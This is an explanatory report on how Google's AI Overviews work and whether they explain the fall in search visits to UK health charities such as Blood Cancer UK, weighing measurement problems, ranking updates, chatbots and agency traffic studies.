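# Google's AI answers and the fall in visits to charity websites

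## How Google's AI answers work and why charities rely on search visits

On 17 August 2026 Press Gazette, a British news trade publication, reported that UK charities were losing website visits as people read AI-written answers on Google instead. Health charities were among the hardest hit. *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (McPhee, 2026) described a search for "what to do when I get blood cancer". Google showed a 270-word summary that drew much of its content from the charity Blood Cancer UK, but the charity's main link was far down the page.

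Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes in reply to a search. Google shows them on the results page, usually above the links to other websites. Few UK organisations can ignore this change, because Google handles more than 90% of general search queries, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2025), the country's competition regulator. But visits to a website can fall for many reasons, so a fall that coincides with AI Overviews may have another cause. Identifying the cause takes some knowledge of how Google makes the summaries and what website owners count.

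### From a search to a summary

When someone searches Google for "symptoms of myeloma", a cancer that starts in the bone marrow, Google first decides whether to show an AI Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), its systems show one when they judge that the summary adds something to the ordinary results and have high confidence in its quality. The company tries to keep AI Overviews away from highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and may leave them out for breaking news. They can appear for health searches, but Google counts health among its "Your Money or Your Life" subjects, for which it sets a higher bar for sources and often adds advice to consult an expert. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that Google publishes no thresholds or list of topics, so researchers can only run large numbers of searches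 and count how often AI Overviews appear. Searches about medical conditions often bring one up.

To find material for an AI answer, Google searches for more than the words the user typed. Its current guide for website owners describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For myeloma, the extra searches might concern early signs, back pain or blood tests. Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages from its index, the stored record of the web that it searches. A page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and is permitted to show an extract from it, and if the site's settings in Search Console, Google's free reporting service for website owners, allow its use in AI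 features.

A custom version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes a summary from the fetched pages and links to pages that support it. In this method, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, the model uses documents it has just received as well as what it learned in training. Google argues that this makes invented statements rarer than in other AI products, but its help page warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

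Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches from the United States in March and April 2026 and found that nearly 30% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same search. Fan-out is a likely reason, since the extra searches turn up pages that the original words did not. The researchers took their searches from lists of trending topics, so the share for British health questions could be quite different. Still, the summary may leave out a charity whose myeloma page is at the top of Google's results and link to one further down.

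The AI Overview sits above the organic results, the unpaid links that Google ranks by relevance and quality. Advertisements can appear above or below the overview. Usually the reader sees the first part of the text and presses "Show more" for the rest. Users cannot switch the feature off. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* offers only a "Web" filter, which a person can select after each search to see plain links.

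Google began showing answers on its results page before generative AI. For years it has placed a "featured snippet", an extract from a single page with a link to it, at the top of some results. When AI Overviews reached the UK, Bennett Gigg recorded a search for the symptoms of meningitis that returned both an AI Overview and a snippet from the NHS (*Google Launches AI Overviews in the UK*, 2024). Some people were therefore already getting their answer without opening a website, and only the increase since AI Overviews arrived can be attributed to them.

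### AI Mode and chatbots

AI Mode is a separate tab in Google Search. It gives an AI-written answer with some links instead of the usual page of results, and users can ask follow-up questions. Google says early users typed questions two or three times as long as ordinary searches. Like AI Overviews, AI Mode uses fan-out, but Google's *AI features and your website* notes that the two may use different models and show different links, so a charity can appear in one and not the other.

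Chatbots such as ChatGPT are separate from Google Search. People have to choose to open a chatbot, whereas an AI Overview appears during an ordinary search whether or not they asked for it. The regulator, the CMA, made a similar distinction when it confirmed that Google has "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on the company. The designation includes AI Overviews and AI Mode but not Google's own chatbot, the Gemini assistant.

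A charity can lose a visit when someone asks ChatGPT about myeloma without opening Google, or when someone searches Google and stops after reading an AI Overview. AI Overviews cause only the second kind of loss. In that case, the person has still made a Google search, and the charity's records may show that Google displayed its link and nobody clicked. Google's figures don't include questions put to ChatGPT.

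### The rollout, and the changes of 2026

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024. On 15 August 2024, Budaraju (2024) announced a rollout over several weeks to the UK and five other countries in *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found AI Overviews in seven countries in 2024 and 229 countries and territories in 2025, on a growing share of searches. AI Mode began to reach British users on 28 July 2025 (Budaraju, 2025, *Google Search*).

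This timeline complicates the charities' account in two ways. The charities that spoke to Press Gazette described falls over the previous 12 months, a period that began about a year after the UK launch of AI Overviews, so the launch cannot explain those falls by itself. The spread of AI Overviews to more searches could, and so could AI Mode or something unrelated to either. Google also announced a "core update", a broad revision of how it ranks websites, on the day of the UK launch, and Bennett Gigg warned charities at the time to expect their search traffic to fluctuate. Any comparison of visits before and after August 2024 would include the effects of both events.

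Google changed the layout of AI Overviews several times during 2026. In May, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes that favoured links: more links beside the relevant sentences, previews of the linked websites, suggestions for further reading and extracts from public discussions. Later that month, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a change that instead made it easier to stay within Google: people everywhere could now ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and go straight into AI Mode, which by then had more than a billion monthly users. In August, custom visual layouts and interactive tools also began to appear in AI Overviews, according to *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (Southern, 2026).

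At the end of August, Google began to open the whole AI Overview automatically for some searches, with no "Show more" button to press. This is the change that matters most for links further down the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) reported that Google confirmed the change and said people find Search more helpful this way. The article called the change bad for publishers, but neither it nor Google gave figures for clicks. *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that by 11 November Google was doing this for all searches for definitions, and that the AI Overview filled the visible part of the page.

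In 2026, AI Overviews began showing readers more of their text without being asked. The reported examples are searches for the meaning of words such as "algorithmic" and "expandable". A search for "define myeloma" would presumably also show more text, but it is less clear whether "symptoms of myeloma" would. The change came after Press Gazette's article, so it cannot have caused the losses that the charities described there.

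### What website owners count

Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* defines an impression as one showing of a website's link to a searcher, and a click as one that takes the searcher to a page outside Google. A click is organic if the link was unpaid, including unpaid links inside an AI Overview. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. In the wider industry, a search referral is a visit to a website from a search engine, and a zero-click search is one after which the person opens no outside website, though studies differ on whether a click on an advertisement counts.

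In this example, which uses invented figures, people search for "symptoms of myeloma" 1,000 times in one month and 1,000 times in a later month, after AI Overviews have appeared. Google shows the charity's link once for each search, nobody clicks more than one link, and there are no advertisements.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions of the charity's link | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Organic clicks to the charity | 200 | 120 |
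| The charity's click-through rate | 20% | 12% |
| Organic clicks to other websites | 500 | 380 |
| Zero-click searches | 300 (30%) | 500 (50%) |

The charity's search referrals from this phrase have fallen from 200 to 120. That is a fall of 40% in visits or of eight percentage points in the click-through rate, though the first sounds far worse. Organic clicks to all websites fell by 29%, from 700 to 500. Published studies report all of these measures, and comparing a figure for one measure with a figure for another leads to wrong conclusions.

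The click-through rate can also fall when a charity has lost no visits. Suppose the charity keeps its 200 clicks, but AI Overviews start to show its link in 600 more searches where it used to be nowhere near the first page, and nobody clicks it there. Impressions rise from 1,000 to 1,600, and the rate drops from 20% to 12.5%. A falling rate is evidence of lost visits only when the number of clicks falls too.

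Google counts an impression for an ordinary link on the results page even if the searcher never scrolls down to it, but counts one for a link inside an AI Overview only when the link comes into view. If a long summary pushes a charity's ordinary link down the page, the charity's reports can therefore show steady impressions even though fewer people see the link.

For a long time charities could not separate these effects in their own data, because Search Console mixed AI Overviews and AI Mode with other search traffic. Google later added a report on its AI features, but Search Engine Journal noted that it launched without click data. Google's current advice to website owners is to look in the report for pages with a high click-through rate, so click data now seems to be available. Charities still cannot see who would have visited if the AI Overview had not been there.

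### Why a charity wants the visit

A news website that shows advertisements loses money directly when a reader stays on Google. It is less obvious what a charity loses, because it gives its information away. Up to a point, an accurate AI Overview even helps the charity do its work, since a worried person learns the symptoms of myeloma, possibly in words from the charity's own page.

The summary may not offer the support that a charity provides alongside the information. Kate Keightley of Blood Cancer UK told McPhee that people who search for these cancers may have just received a diagnosis, may be worried about symptoms, or may be trying to understand a loved one's treatment. They often need more than the fact they searched for. A charity's page on a disease can list symptoms next to the number of a nurse-staffed helpline, a link to a patient forum, and a newsletter sign-up form, so someone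 who came for a definition may end up talking to a nurse. Charity Digital's *How to maximise website traffic from AI searches* reports fear in the sector that people who never reach a charity's website will not find the support they need.

Search visits can also lead to donations, though usually more slowly. A patient's daughter might read the page, sign up for the newsletter, and a year later run a sponsored race or make a donation. AI Overviews also appear in searches by people who already want to give. In August 2024, Bennett Gigg searched for the best way of donating to Gaza and got an AI Overview that suggested UN Crisis Relief and Oxfam, while the British Red Cross appeared in a separate featured snippet. In searches like this, whether a charity appears in the summary or below it may decide whether it gets the donation.

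Many charities also reach searchers through Google Ad Grants, which gives eligible non-profits free search advertising worth up to $10,000 a month. The advertisements appear beside the results when people search for relevant terms, and charities use them to publicise their work and find donors and volunteers. Google says that since 2003 it has given more than $10 billion of advertising to over 115,000 organisations in 51 countries. A visit through one of these advertisements is a search referral but not an organic click, so studies of organic traffic don't count it.

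Early evidence suggests that Ad Grants may not get around the problem, even though advertisements can sit above an AI Overview. In *How AI is reshaping search for health charities*, Mackereth and Foong, who advise charities at the digital agency Torchbox, found that impressions rose and click-through rates fell among their health clients in Ad Grants traffic as well as in organic search.

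## What six charities told Press Gazette in August 2026

McPhee lists six charities that reported falling website traffic over the previous 12 months: Blood Cancer UK, Mind, the Mental Health Foundation, The Brain Tumour Charity, Save the Children and "Cancer UK". Only two gave percentages, Blood Cancer UK for individual pages and The Brain Tumour Charity for its web traffic as a whole. Save the Children said its clicks and impressions were down, and Mind and the Mental Health Foundation reported a significant fall. Mind's comments were mostly about people who turn to chatbots, and the Foundation's were about whether a lost visit matters if the person found good information anyway.

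"Cancer UK" appears once, in the list, with no figure or quotation. Several British charities have names ending in those words, and McPhee does not specify which one it is. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that retold the story the same day, overstated what Press Gazette published by writing that all six charities had "supplied traffic data".

### Blood Cancer UK's page figures

Kate Keightley, an associate director at Blood Cancer UK, gave the most detailed numbers. They are changes in page views, the number of times people loaded each page.

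| Page | What it is about | Change in views |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | Cancer in which the bone marrow makes abnormal blood cells, usually white ones | −53% |
| MGUS (monoclonal gammopathy of undetermined significance) | An abnormal protein in the blood, usually harmless, which sometimes comes before myeloma | −45% |
| Myeloma | Cancer of plasma cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies | −32% |
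| Lymphoma | Cancer of lymphocytes, another kind of white blood cell, often in the lymph nodes | −28% |
| AML (acute myeloid leukaemia) and MDS (myelodysplastic syndromes) | AML is a fast-growing leukaemia. In MDS the bone marrow makes blood cells that do not work, and it can develop into AML | −20% |
| MPN (myeloproliferative neoplasms) | Rare cancers in which the bone marrow makes too many blood cells | −17% |
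| General information hub | Blood cancer as a whole | Fairly stable |
| Online community forum | Conversations between people affected by blood cancer | +86% |

Patients can find fuller definitions in Leukaemia UK's *Understanding blood cancer*, Macmillan Cancer Support's *Blood cancer* and the Institute of Cancer Research's *What is blood cancer?* (2025). The forum's average engagement rate also rose, by 143%, though McPhee does not explain how the charity measures engagement.

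Keightley concluded that the charity was losing visits from "narrow, factual searches", which AI Overviews can answer directly, and that people had not lost interest in its health information as a whole. The main evidence for this is that views of the hub stayed stable. They should have dropped too if fewer people had been worried about blood cancer, or if the charity's software had started to miss some visitors. The cause must therefore affect the disease pages but have little effect on the hub. AI Overviews could do that, because someone who searches for "what is MGUS" can read a complete answer on Google, while someone who opens the hub may not yet know what to ask.

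The Brain Tumour Charity described a similar split. Its website officer, Russ Peach, said web traffic had fallen by about 27%, mostly on the support and information pages that people find through unpaid search. Fundraising pages, which get their visitors from campaigns, were less affected, and donations stayed fairly constant. The 27% figure covers the whole site, so the information pages must have lost a larger share of their visitors. Because two charities separately reported losses on pages that people find through search, chance is a less likely explanation.

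### What the page figures leave unexplained

Narrower pages didn't consistently lose more of their views. The page on AML, one type of leukaemia, lost 20%, while the leukaemia page lost 53%. The page on MPN, a group of rare diseases, lost the least. MGUS fits Keightley's account better, because many people probably first see the term in a test result and only want to know what it means.

Her account could still be right despite this. Google may show AI Overviews more often for common diseases than for rare ones, or people who search for AML may more often be patients who want more than a summary. Both are guesses, which someone could check by running the searches.

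McPhee's example of a search, "What to do when I get blood cancer", also fits this explanation poorly. It is an open question that might lead someone to the general hub, and Google still answered it with 270 words. If AI Overviews answer broad questions as well as narrow factual ones, something else must explain why the hub kept its readers. Perhaps most of them come from the charity's homepage, a leaflet or a search for the charity's name, in which case the hub never depended much on questions typed into Google.

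The article does not divide the page views by source, so the share that came from Google is unknown. The loss of visits from Google could be larger or smaller than the 53% fall in views of the leukaemia page. Suppose the page used to get 1,000 views a month, 800 from search and 200 from newsletters and links on other pages, and now gets 470. If the 200 other views held steady, search views fell from 800 to 270, a drop of 66%. If the charity also sent out fewer newsletters and the other views shrank to 50, search views fell to 420, a drop of just under half. For comparison, PPC Land cites a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks by 39.8% on average.

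McPhee doesn't give exact dates for Blood Cancer UK's comparison either. If it compares a single month with the same month a year earlier, the change could reflect one busy week in the news. Comparing two full years would even out seasonal swings.

The published figures also cover only part of the website. Blood Cancer UK has separate pages on signs and symptoms, diagnostic tests, and prognosis. These would be a good test of Keightley's idea, because people visit them with specific questions. Her explanation would be much stronger if views of these pages fell as much as views of the disease pages, and doubtful if they held steady.

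Keightley saw the forum's growth as a sign that people want to hear from others who have been through the same illness, which an AI summary cannot offer. That is plausible, but a redesign or a membership drive could have produced the same rise. McPhee gives only percentages, so the extra forum views could be far more or far fewer than the lost page views.

### Save the Children and the problem with impressions

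Save the Children found that it had fewer clicks and impressions in July 2026 than in July 2025. Over the same year, it appeared in AI Overviews far more often. Ruby Harrison-Stock, its senior digital experience manager, said that AI Overviews and tools like ChatGPT had "fundamentally changed search behaviour". But she said the charity did not think anyone could isolate AI as the single cause of a decline, because people's search habits, Google's algorithms and the platforms were all changing at once.

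The fall in impressions would be surprising if AI Overviews were the main cause. An AI Overview takes clicks away from a link that Google still shows, so clicks should fall while impressions stay level or rise. Mackereth and Foong saw this pattern at ten health charities between April 2024 and June 2025, when average impressions rose as clicks fell. When both fall, the likely explanation is that Google showed the charity's links less often, either because they ranked lower or because fewer people searched for the subjects they cover.

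In this case, though, the fall in impressions may not be real. Google twice changed how it counts them between July 2025 and July 2026, and both changes would lower the reported number.

Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console* states that Search Console recorded impressions inaccurately from 13 May 2025 until 27 April 2026. The error, since corrected, made the numbers too high, according to Search Engine Land's *Google is fixing a Search Console bug that inflated impression counts*. It affected July 2025 but not July 2026, so a website's recorded impressions could fall between those months even if Google displayed its links just as often. Google says the error did not affect clicks.

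The other change came in September 2025. Until then, anyone could add "num=100" to the address of a Google search and get 100 results on one page instead of about ten. Ordinary users rarely did this, but companies that sell ranking reports used automated programs to load these pages in bulk. A link in 80th place, which hardly anyone would reach, could gain an impression each time. When Google stopped accepting the setting, many of those impressions disappeared. Goodwin reports in *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100* that Tyler Gargula, of the marketing agency LOCOMOTIVE, checked 319 websites and found that 87.7% had lost impressions. Google later confirmed that it does not officially support the setting, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Impressions Drop Impact With Google Blocking Bots* (2025).

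McPhee does not say where Save the Children got its numbers. If they came from Search Console, the logging error and the programs that collect rankings probably made the July 2025 impressions figure too high, so the drop in impressions is weak evidence. The drop in clicks is stronger evidence, because the error did not affect clicks and the programs have no reason to click on links. Neither problem affects Blood Cancer UK's figures, which are page views counted on the charity's own website.

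False impressions can also hide a loss of clicks. Suppose that in July 2025 Google showed a charity's link to people 1,000 times, Search Console added 400 impressions that no person saw, and 100 people clicked. The reported click-through rate was 7.1%. A year later the false impressions have gone, Google again shows the link 1,000 times, and 80 people click. The reported rate has risen to 8%, although the charity has lost a fifth of its clicks.

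The same inflation may have contributed to the rising impressions at Mackereth and Foong's ten charities. Goodwin quotes the search specialist Brodie Clark, who suggested that automated programs had distorted Search Console data for years. The logging error could have affected only the last few weeks of the ten charities' figures. Charities will have to wait until May 2027 to compare a month's impressions with those of the same month a year earlier without either distortion.

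### Other possible causes

PPC Land argues that charity pages show the effect of AI answers "without the confounding variables" that complicate commercial publishers' figures. Charities do avoid some of those complications, since they don't use paywalls or depend on the advertising market. But Google ranks their pages with the same systems as everyone else's, and their readers can use ChatGPT too, so ranking changes or a shift to ChatGPT could also reduce their visits.

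The 12 months began about a year after AI Overviews launched in the UK, so the charities' starting figures already excluded any visits lost in that first year. If AI Overviews reduced visits in both years, the total effect since the launch could be larger than the falls the charities describe.

A second-year effect is quite likely, and a British charity could well have lost more visits to AI answers in the year to August 2026 than in the year before, because Google kept showing AI Overviews on more searches. Ofcom (2025), the UK communications regulator, put the share of searches with an AI Overview at about 30%. Herdl's *Google AI Overviews Now Appear in 43% of Searches* cites American figures from the data company Similarweb, in which the share rose from 15% to 43% in one year. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported an estimate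 of about 48% from another company, Semrush. Similarweb also found that visits to AI Mode more than doubled between June 2025 and May 2026.

Changes in Google's rankings are a serious alternative explanation for the fall in visits. Google lists three core updates during the 12 months, starting on 11 December 2025, 27 March 2026 and 21 May 2026. The December update seems to have hit health websites hard. PPC Land reported that, in data published by the search specialist Lily Ray, several established health publishers had lost much of their visibility in Google's results. GSQi's *The Core Before Christmas* also describes big swings among health and medical sites. *Times and Substack among few UK winners in December Google update* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that The Guardian, The Telegraph and The Independent were among the losers in Britain.

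None of these reports includes results for the six charities, and the update may even have helped them. When a commercial health site drops from second place to ninth, other sites move up, and a charity could be one of them. But a core update can lower one page on a website without moving another, so it could also cause losses on the leukaemia page and none on the hub. Blood Cancer UK could check this by comparing its leukaemia page's position in Google's results before and after each update. It would need ranking records from a source other than Search Console, because Google's logging error also distorted the average position shown there.

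Chatbots would produce almost the same pattern as AI Overviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Nicolas Padilla and three colleagues, who followed 2,041 Americans as they began to use chatbots in the tools' first year. Their web searches hardly changed for about five months, then fell, eventually to 21.7% below their average before they started. Searches with question words such as "what" and "how" dropped sharply, while searches for a website by name held steady. If the same happened to a blood cancer charity, its pages that answer questions would get fewer visits, and the pages people look for by name would get about as many as before.

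The chatbots in that study were early ones, and the people who started using them in 2023 were probably not typical of people who look up leukaemia. But many more people use chatbots now. According to Ofcom, ChatGPT had 1.8 billion visits from the UK in the first eight months of 2025, up from 368 million in the same months of 2024. Mind told McPhee that in its own research 60% of people were turning to chatbots for mental health support, although the article does not describe who took part. Some of the charities' losses could therefore be due to AI other than Google's.

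Impressions could in principle separate these two causes, since a charity loses both the impression and the click when someone asks ChatGPT instead of Google. But the counting problems of 2025 and 2026 make this comparison unreliable for the year the charities described.

Demand for particular subjects can also shift. A famous person's diagnosis or a television storyline can send thousands of people to one page for a few weeks, so that a year later visits to that page appear to have collapsed. Steady visits to the hub make a general loss of interest in blood cancer unlikely, but they do not rule out an unusually busy year for leukaemia followed by a normal one. The article does not give the number of searches for "leukaemia" in both years, which would settle this.

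Finally, a charity may have changed its website or the way it counts visits. Many sites count visitors only after they accept cookies, so a new consent banner can remove a large share of visits from the statistics overnight. That would normally lower every page's count, including the hub's, so it is a poor explanation for Blood Cancer UK's figures. It could more easily explain The Brain Tumour Charity's 27% fall, but Peach said the losses were mostly on information pages, which makes this less likely. A reorganised website is harder to rule out. If a charity moves part of its leukaemia page to new pages on symptoms and treatment, the old page loses views even though as many people read the material as before.

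Blood Cancer UK's figures are good evidence that something reduced visits to its disease pages in particular. AI Overviews are a likely and probably important cause, but a change in search rankings or the spread of chatbots could explain the same figures. A stronger test would compare pages on topics where Google began showing AI Overviews during the year with similar pages on topics where it didn't.

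### Which charities answered

McPhee does not say how many charities Press Gazette approached. A charity with steady traffic had less reason to reply to a journalist asking about losses, and its answer would have been less interesting to quote. Press Gazette also already knew the story from data it had published in May 2026. The data, from the search analytics company Sistrix, covered nine news brands, and health was the topic that AI Overviews affected most. All six charities reported falling traffic, but an inquiry like this would have produced roughly that result whether most charities were losing visits or only some.

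A larger survey had more mixed results. The Patient Information Forum (PIF), a membership body for organisations that produce health information, heard from 62 of its members between August and October 2025. Just over six in ten reported fewer website sessions since the launch of AI Overviews, according to PIF's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* (2025). Among those, the most common drop was between 11% and 25%. The Brain Tumour Charity's 27% is just above that range. Most of Blood Cancer UK's figures are further above it, but they describe single pages, which can lose a far larger share of their visits than a whole website does. PIF's members chose whether to respond, and the survey covered an earlier period, so six in ten may be too high or too low for health charities in 2026.

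Few other charities have published comparable figures under their own names. In March 2025 the Patient Information Forum (PIF) and the end-of-life charity Marie Curie held an online meeting of 70 health organisations. Half reported a fall in traffic, and 70% of that half, or about a third of all those present, blamed AI Overviews. The report of the meeting, *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, lists dozens of charities that endorsed it but gives no traffic figure for any of them. The private healthcare company Bupa told the organisers that its traffic had fallen in direct correlation with the launch of AI Overviews, but the report does not give the size of the fall.

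## Traffic measured across groups of charity and non-profit websites

The six charities in Press Gazette's article may not be typical. Studies of larger groups of websites can show whether many others lost search visits at the same time. Most of these studies come from agencies that sell help with search, and several measured their own clients, who may have hired them because traffic was falling. The results also differed, even over partly overlapping periods. One agency found that search visits to American non-profits had fallen by 35%, while another estimated that visits to British charities had grown by 12.5%.

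### The British figures

Torchbox's ten clients received fewer clicks but more impressions. All ten work in health, which makes them the group most like the charities that spoke to McPhee. Mackereth and Foong attribute the extra impressions to AI Overviews, which usually link to more sources than ordinary results. They give no percentage for the fall in clicks. Their charts run from April 2024 to June 2025, so only April, May and June appear in both years, and part of the change over the other months could be seasonal.

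One Further, a consultancy for arts organisations, measured the change in search traffic at 100 British museums, theatres, galleries and heritage sites. Many of these are charities, though people who look up a theatre often want tickets and opening times. Downs and Unitt (2025), in *The Impact of AI Overviews in the Cultural Sector*, compared January to July 2025 with the same months of 2024. Search traffic fell by 10%, and 80 of the 100 organisations lost visits. A year earlier, when traffic rose by 30%, only three had lost visits. Downs and Cohen (2026) repeated the comparison in an update with the same title and found a further fall of 18%, with visits down at 79 organisations.

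Compounding these percentages gives a rough picture of four years.

| January to July | Change from the year before | Level, if 2023 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 100 |
| 2024 | +30% | 130 |
| 2025 | −10% | 117 |
| 2026 | −18% | 96 |

By this arithmetic, search traffic in early 2026 was 26% below its 2024 level but only 4% below its 2023 level, so the size of the fall depends heavily on the 2024 figure. Downs and Unitt call 2024 a good year for traffic from Google, which was reporting growth in searches at the time. But a 30% rise that reached 97 of 100 organisations is remarkably uniform, and part of it may come from how One Further measured traffic.

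The figures are estimates from Semrush, which has no access to a website's own records. Tools of this kind estimate traffic from the phrases a site ranks for, how often people search for each phrase, and the share of clicks a link in that position normally gets. If Semrush became better at finding the phrases, its estimates would rise for nearly every site at once, even if actual visits had not changed. Downs and Unitt have compared Semrush's estimates with Google Analytics, which counts visits on the site itself, and say the estimates are usually "in the right ballpark".

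In the monthly figures, most of the fall seems to have happened during 2025. Traffic dropped through the first half of that year, was lower again by early 2026, and then stayed at about that level. The gap between the two years narrowed towards July 2026, but Downs and Cohen warn that this was a slower decline and not a recovery. The average organisation's share of appearances in the AI Overviews relevant to it rose from about 6% to about 16%. Downs and Cohen are unsure how reliable these figures are, and the organisations don't seem to have gained many visits from the extra exposure.

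Tank, a marketing agency in Nottingham, got a much milder result for charities. It used Ahrefs, a rival of Semrush, to estimate traffic for 800 organisations, 50 in each of 16 sectors. According to PPC Land, Tank compared the year from 28 August 2023 with the year from 28 August 2024, so the second year began about two weeks after the UK launch. Charity traffic grew by 15% in the first year and 12.5% in the second, while growth in healthcare slowed from 13.6% to 10%.

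A charity that started with 1,000 search visits a month and grew at these rates would have had 1,150 after one year and about 1,294 after two. If growth had stayed at 15%, it would have had about 1,323 after two years, so the slowdown left it with roughly 2% fewer visits. PPC Land's headline figure of an 86% collapse refers to the fall in the growth rate across all 16 sectors, from 26.3% to 3.7%, which means traffic still rose.

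NonProfit PRO's *Charity Site Traffic Growth Slows by 2.5% as AI Search Rolls Out* reprints Tank's press release. According to the release, the number of charity pages among the top 100 search results fell by 28.9%, the largest drop of any sector, even though charity traffic grew. Tank suggests that people who search for charities often mean to donate or volunteer, so they click anyway. A simpler explanation is that a page in 90th place gets hardly any clicks, so a site can lose hundreds of such pages from the results without losing many readers.

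An AI Overview doesn't remove a page from the top 100. Google withdrew the setting for 100 results in September 2025, after Tank's data ended, so that didn't cause the drop. The drop more likely reflects changes in Google's rankings or in the phrases Ahrefs tracks.

### Non-profits in the United States

Blue State, an agency that works with non-profits on fundraising and marketing, found the largest fall when it examined 24 American non-profit websites. According to Candid, which publishes research on the non-profit sector, these sites received 35% fewer unpaid visits from search engines between January and October 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

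M+R, another agency for non-profits, collected data from 180 mostly American organisations for its 2026 Benchmarks study. Unpaid search brought 39% of their visits in 2025, and the number of these visits fell during the year. M+R blames zero-click searches and chatbots. But a decline within one calendar year is hard to interpret, because interest in charities varies with the seasons and the news. Cuts to federal funding hit many of these organisations in 2025, and if the publicity peaked early in the year, searches would have fallen afterwards anyway.

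In *Searches up, traffic down* (November 2025), Diego Ruiz and two colleagues at M+R described an "AI search cliff" at 17 non-profits. The title matches the pattern at Torchbox's clients.

If a non-profit gets 39% of its visits from unpaid search, M+R's average, an 18% fall in search visits lowers its total traffic by about 7%, as long as other visits hold steady. The Brain Tumour Charity reported a 27% fall in all its web traffic. Unpaid search alone could cause that only if search visits fell by 69% at a charity with M+R's average share, or by 34% at one that gets 80% of its visitors from search. Health charities may well depend on search more than the average non-profit does, so the same change at Google would reduce their total traffic more.

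The most recent American figures come from The Brick Factory, an agency that manages websites for non-profits, trade associations and universities. It used Google Analytics to compare January to May 2026 with the same months of 2025 on about 70 sites. Search traffic fell at 73% of them. The median change was a fall of 15.8%, but the total for all the sites fell by only 7.2%, from about 9.08 million visits to 8.43 million.

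If every site had lost 15.8%, the total would have dropped to about 7.65 million. The Brick Factory attributes the difference of some 780,000 visits to a handful of sites that grew sharply, usually because their subject was in the news. Each site counts once towards the median, but a site with a million visits affects the total as much as 100 sites with 10,000 each. A charity can use the median to judge whether its own loss is normal. The total is more useful for judging how many people still reach these websites through search.

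A group's total traffic can look worse or better than traffic at a typical site. Among The Brick Factory's company clients, half the sites gained traffic and half lost it, but the group's total fell by 19.6%, mostly because of a couple of large sites. PPC Land reported on a study of 44 large American publishers in which the group's estimated search traffic grew by about 5% after AI Overviews arrived, even though most of the publishers fared badly.

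Non-profits did better than The Brick Factory's other clients. Their median fall in traffic was 6.2%, their total traffic fell by 2.2%, and about a third of the sites grew. Trade associations, whose sites mostly explain topics and answer factual questions, had a median fall of 44.4%. A health charity's disease pages are closer to that kind of reference material than to a campaign group's news page, so the average for non-profits may understate the fall a health charity should expect.

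### Why the results differ

| Study | Websites | Source of figures | Periods compared | Change in search visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackereth and Foong | 10 UK health charities | Google clicks | April 2024 to June 2025 | Down, no percentage |
| Tank, as reported by PPC Land | 50 UK charities and non-profits | Ahrefs estimates | Year to August 2025 and the year before | +12.5% |
| Downs and Unitt | 100 UK cultural organisations | Semrush estimates | January–July 2025 and 2024 | −10% |
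| Blue State | 24 US non-profits | Website traffic data | January–October 2025 and 2024 | −35% |
| Downs and Cohen | The same 100 UK cultural organisations | Semrush estimates | January–July 2026 and 2025 | −18% |
| The Brick Factory | The non-profits among its clients | Google Analytics | January–May 2026 and 2025 | −2.2% in total, −6.2% for the median site |

Tank is the only source to report growth, partly because of the period its data covers. More than half of its second year had passed by March 2025, when Google extended AI Overviews in the UK to searches about entertainment, restaurants and travel, as Downs and Unitt describe. Google continued to add AI Overviews to more searches after Tank's data ended.

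The subjects people search for probably explain more. Tank's travel and tourism companies went from 34.7% growth to a 1.6% fall, a swing of about 36 percentage points. Downs and Unitt found a swing of 40 points at museums and theatres, which people often look up when they plan a trip. Two different tools gave roughly similar results for similar kinds of organisation, and Tank's charities seem to have had an easier year than either group. Tank doesn't separate health charities from the others in its sample. If most of the 50 were animal shelters, aid agencies and grant-makers, their traffic would be weak evidence about searches for leukaemia.

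Outside estimates may also miss part of the effect. If a tool assumes that the top link always gets the same share of clicks, its estimate will change only when the site's ranking or the number of searches changes, not when an AI Overview reduces clicks on that link. A website's own records reflect that loss, which may be one reason Blue State found a much larger fall than Tank or One Further did.

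But The Brick Factory also used websites' own records, for a later year, and its non-profits lost little traffic. Most of the losses at American sites may have happened by the end of 2025, since AI Overviews launched there three months before they reached Britain. Checking this would require figures for the same American sites in both years.

### What happened to commercial health sites

Commercial publishers have much larger datasets, some of which separate health from other subjects. Tobitt (2026), in *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews*, reported Sistrix's estimates of how often news brands' pages competed with an AI Overview in UK searches between January and April 2026. The estimates were 72% for health, 47% for technology, 39% for travel and 5% for football.

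These percentages measure exposure to AI Overviews, not lost visits. The health figure averages only three news brands, ranging from 59% for the Daily Mail to 87% for The Sun. A newspaper's health section may also attract quite different searches from a charity's page on myeloma.

Index Exchange's *AI’s Impact on Publishers* gives figures somewhat closer to visits. Index Exchange, which runs a marketplace for online advertising space, counted ad requests from 1,200 publishers through 2025. A web page sends an ad request when it has space to sell. Requests fell at 69% of the publishers, and the average decline was 14%. They fell by 40 to 50% at health and careers sites, but by only 7% at news and politics sites.

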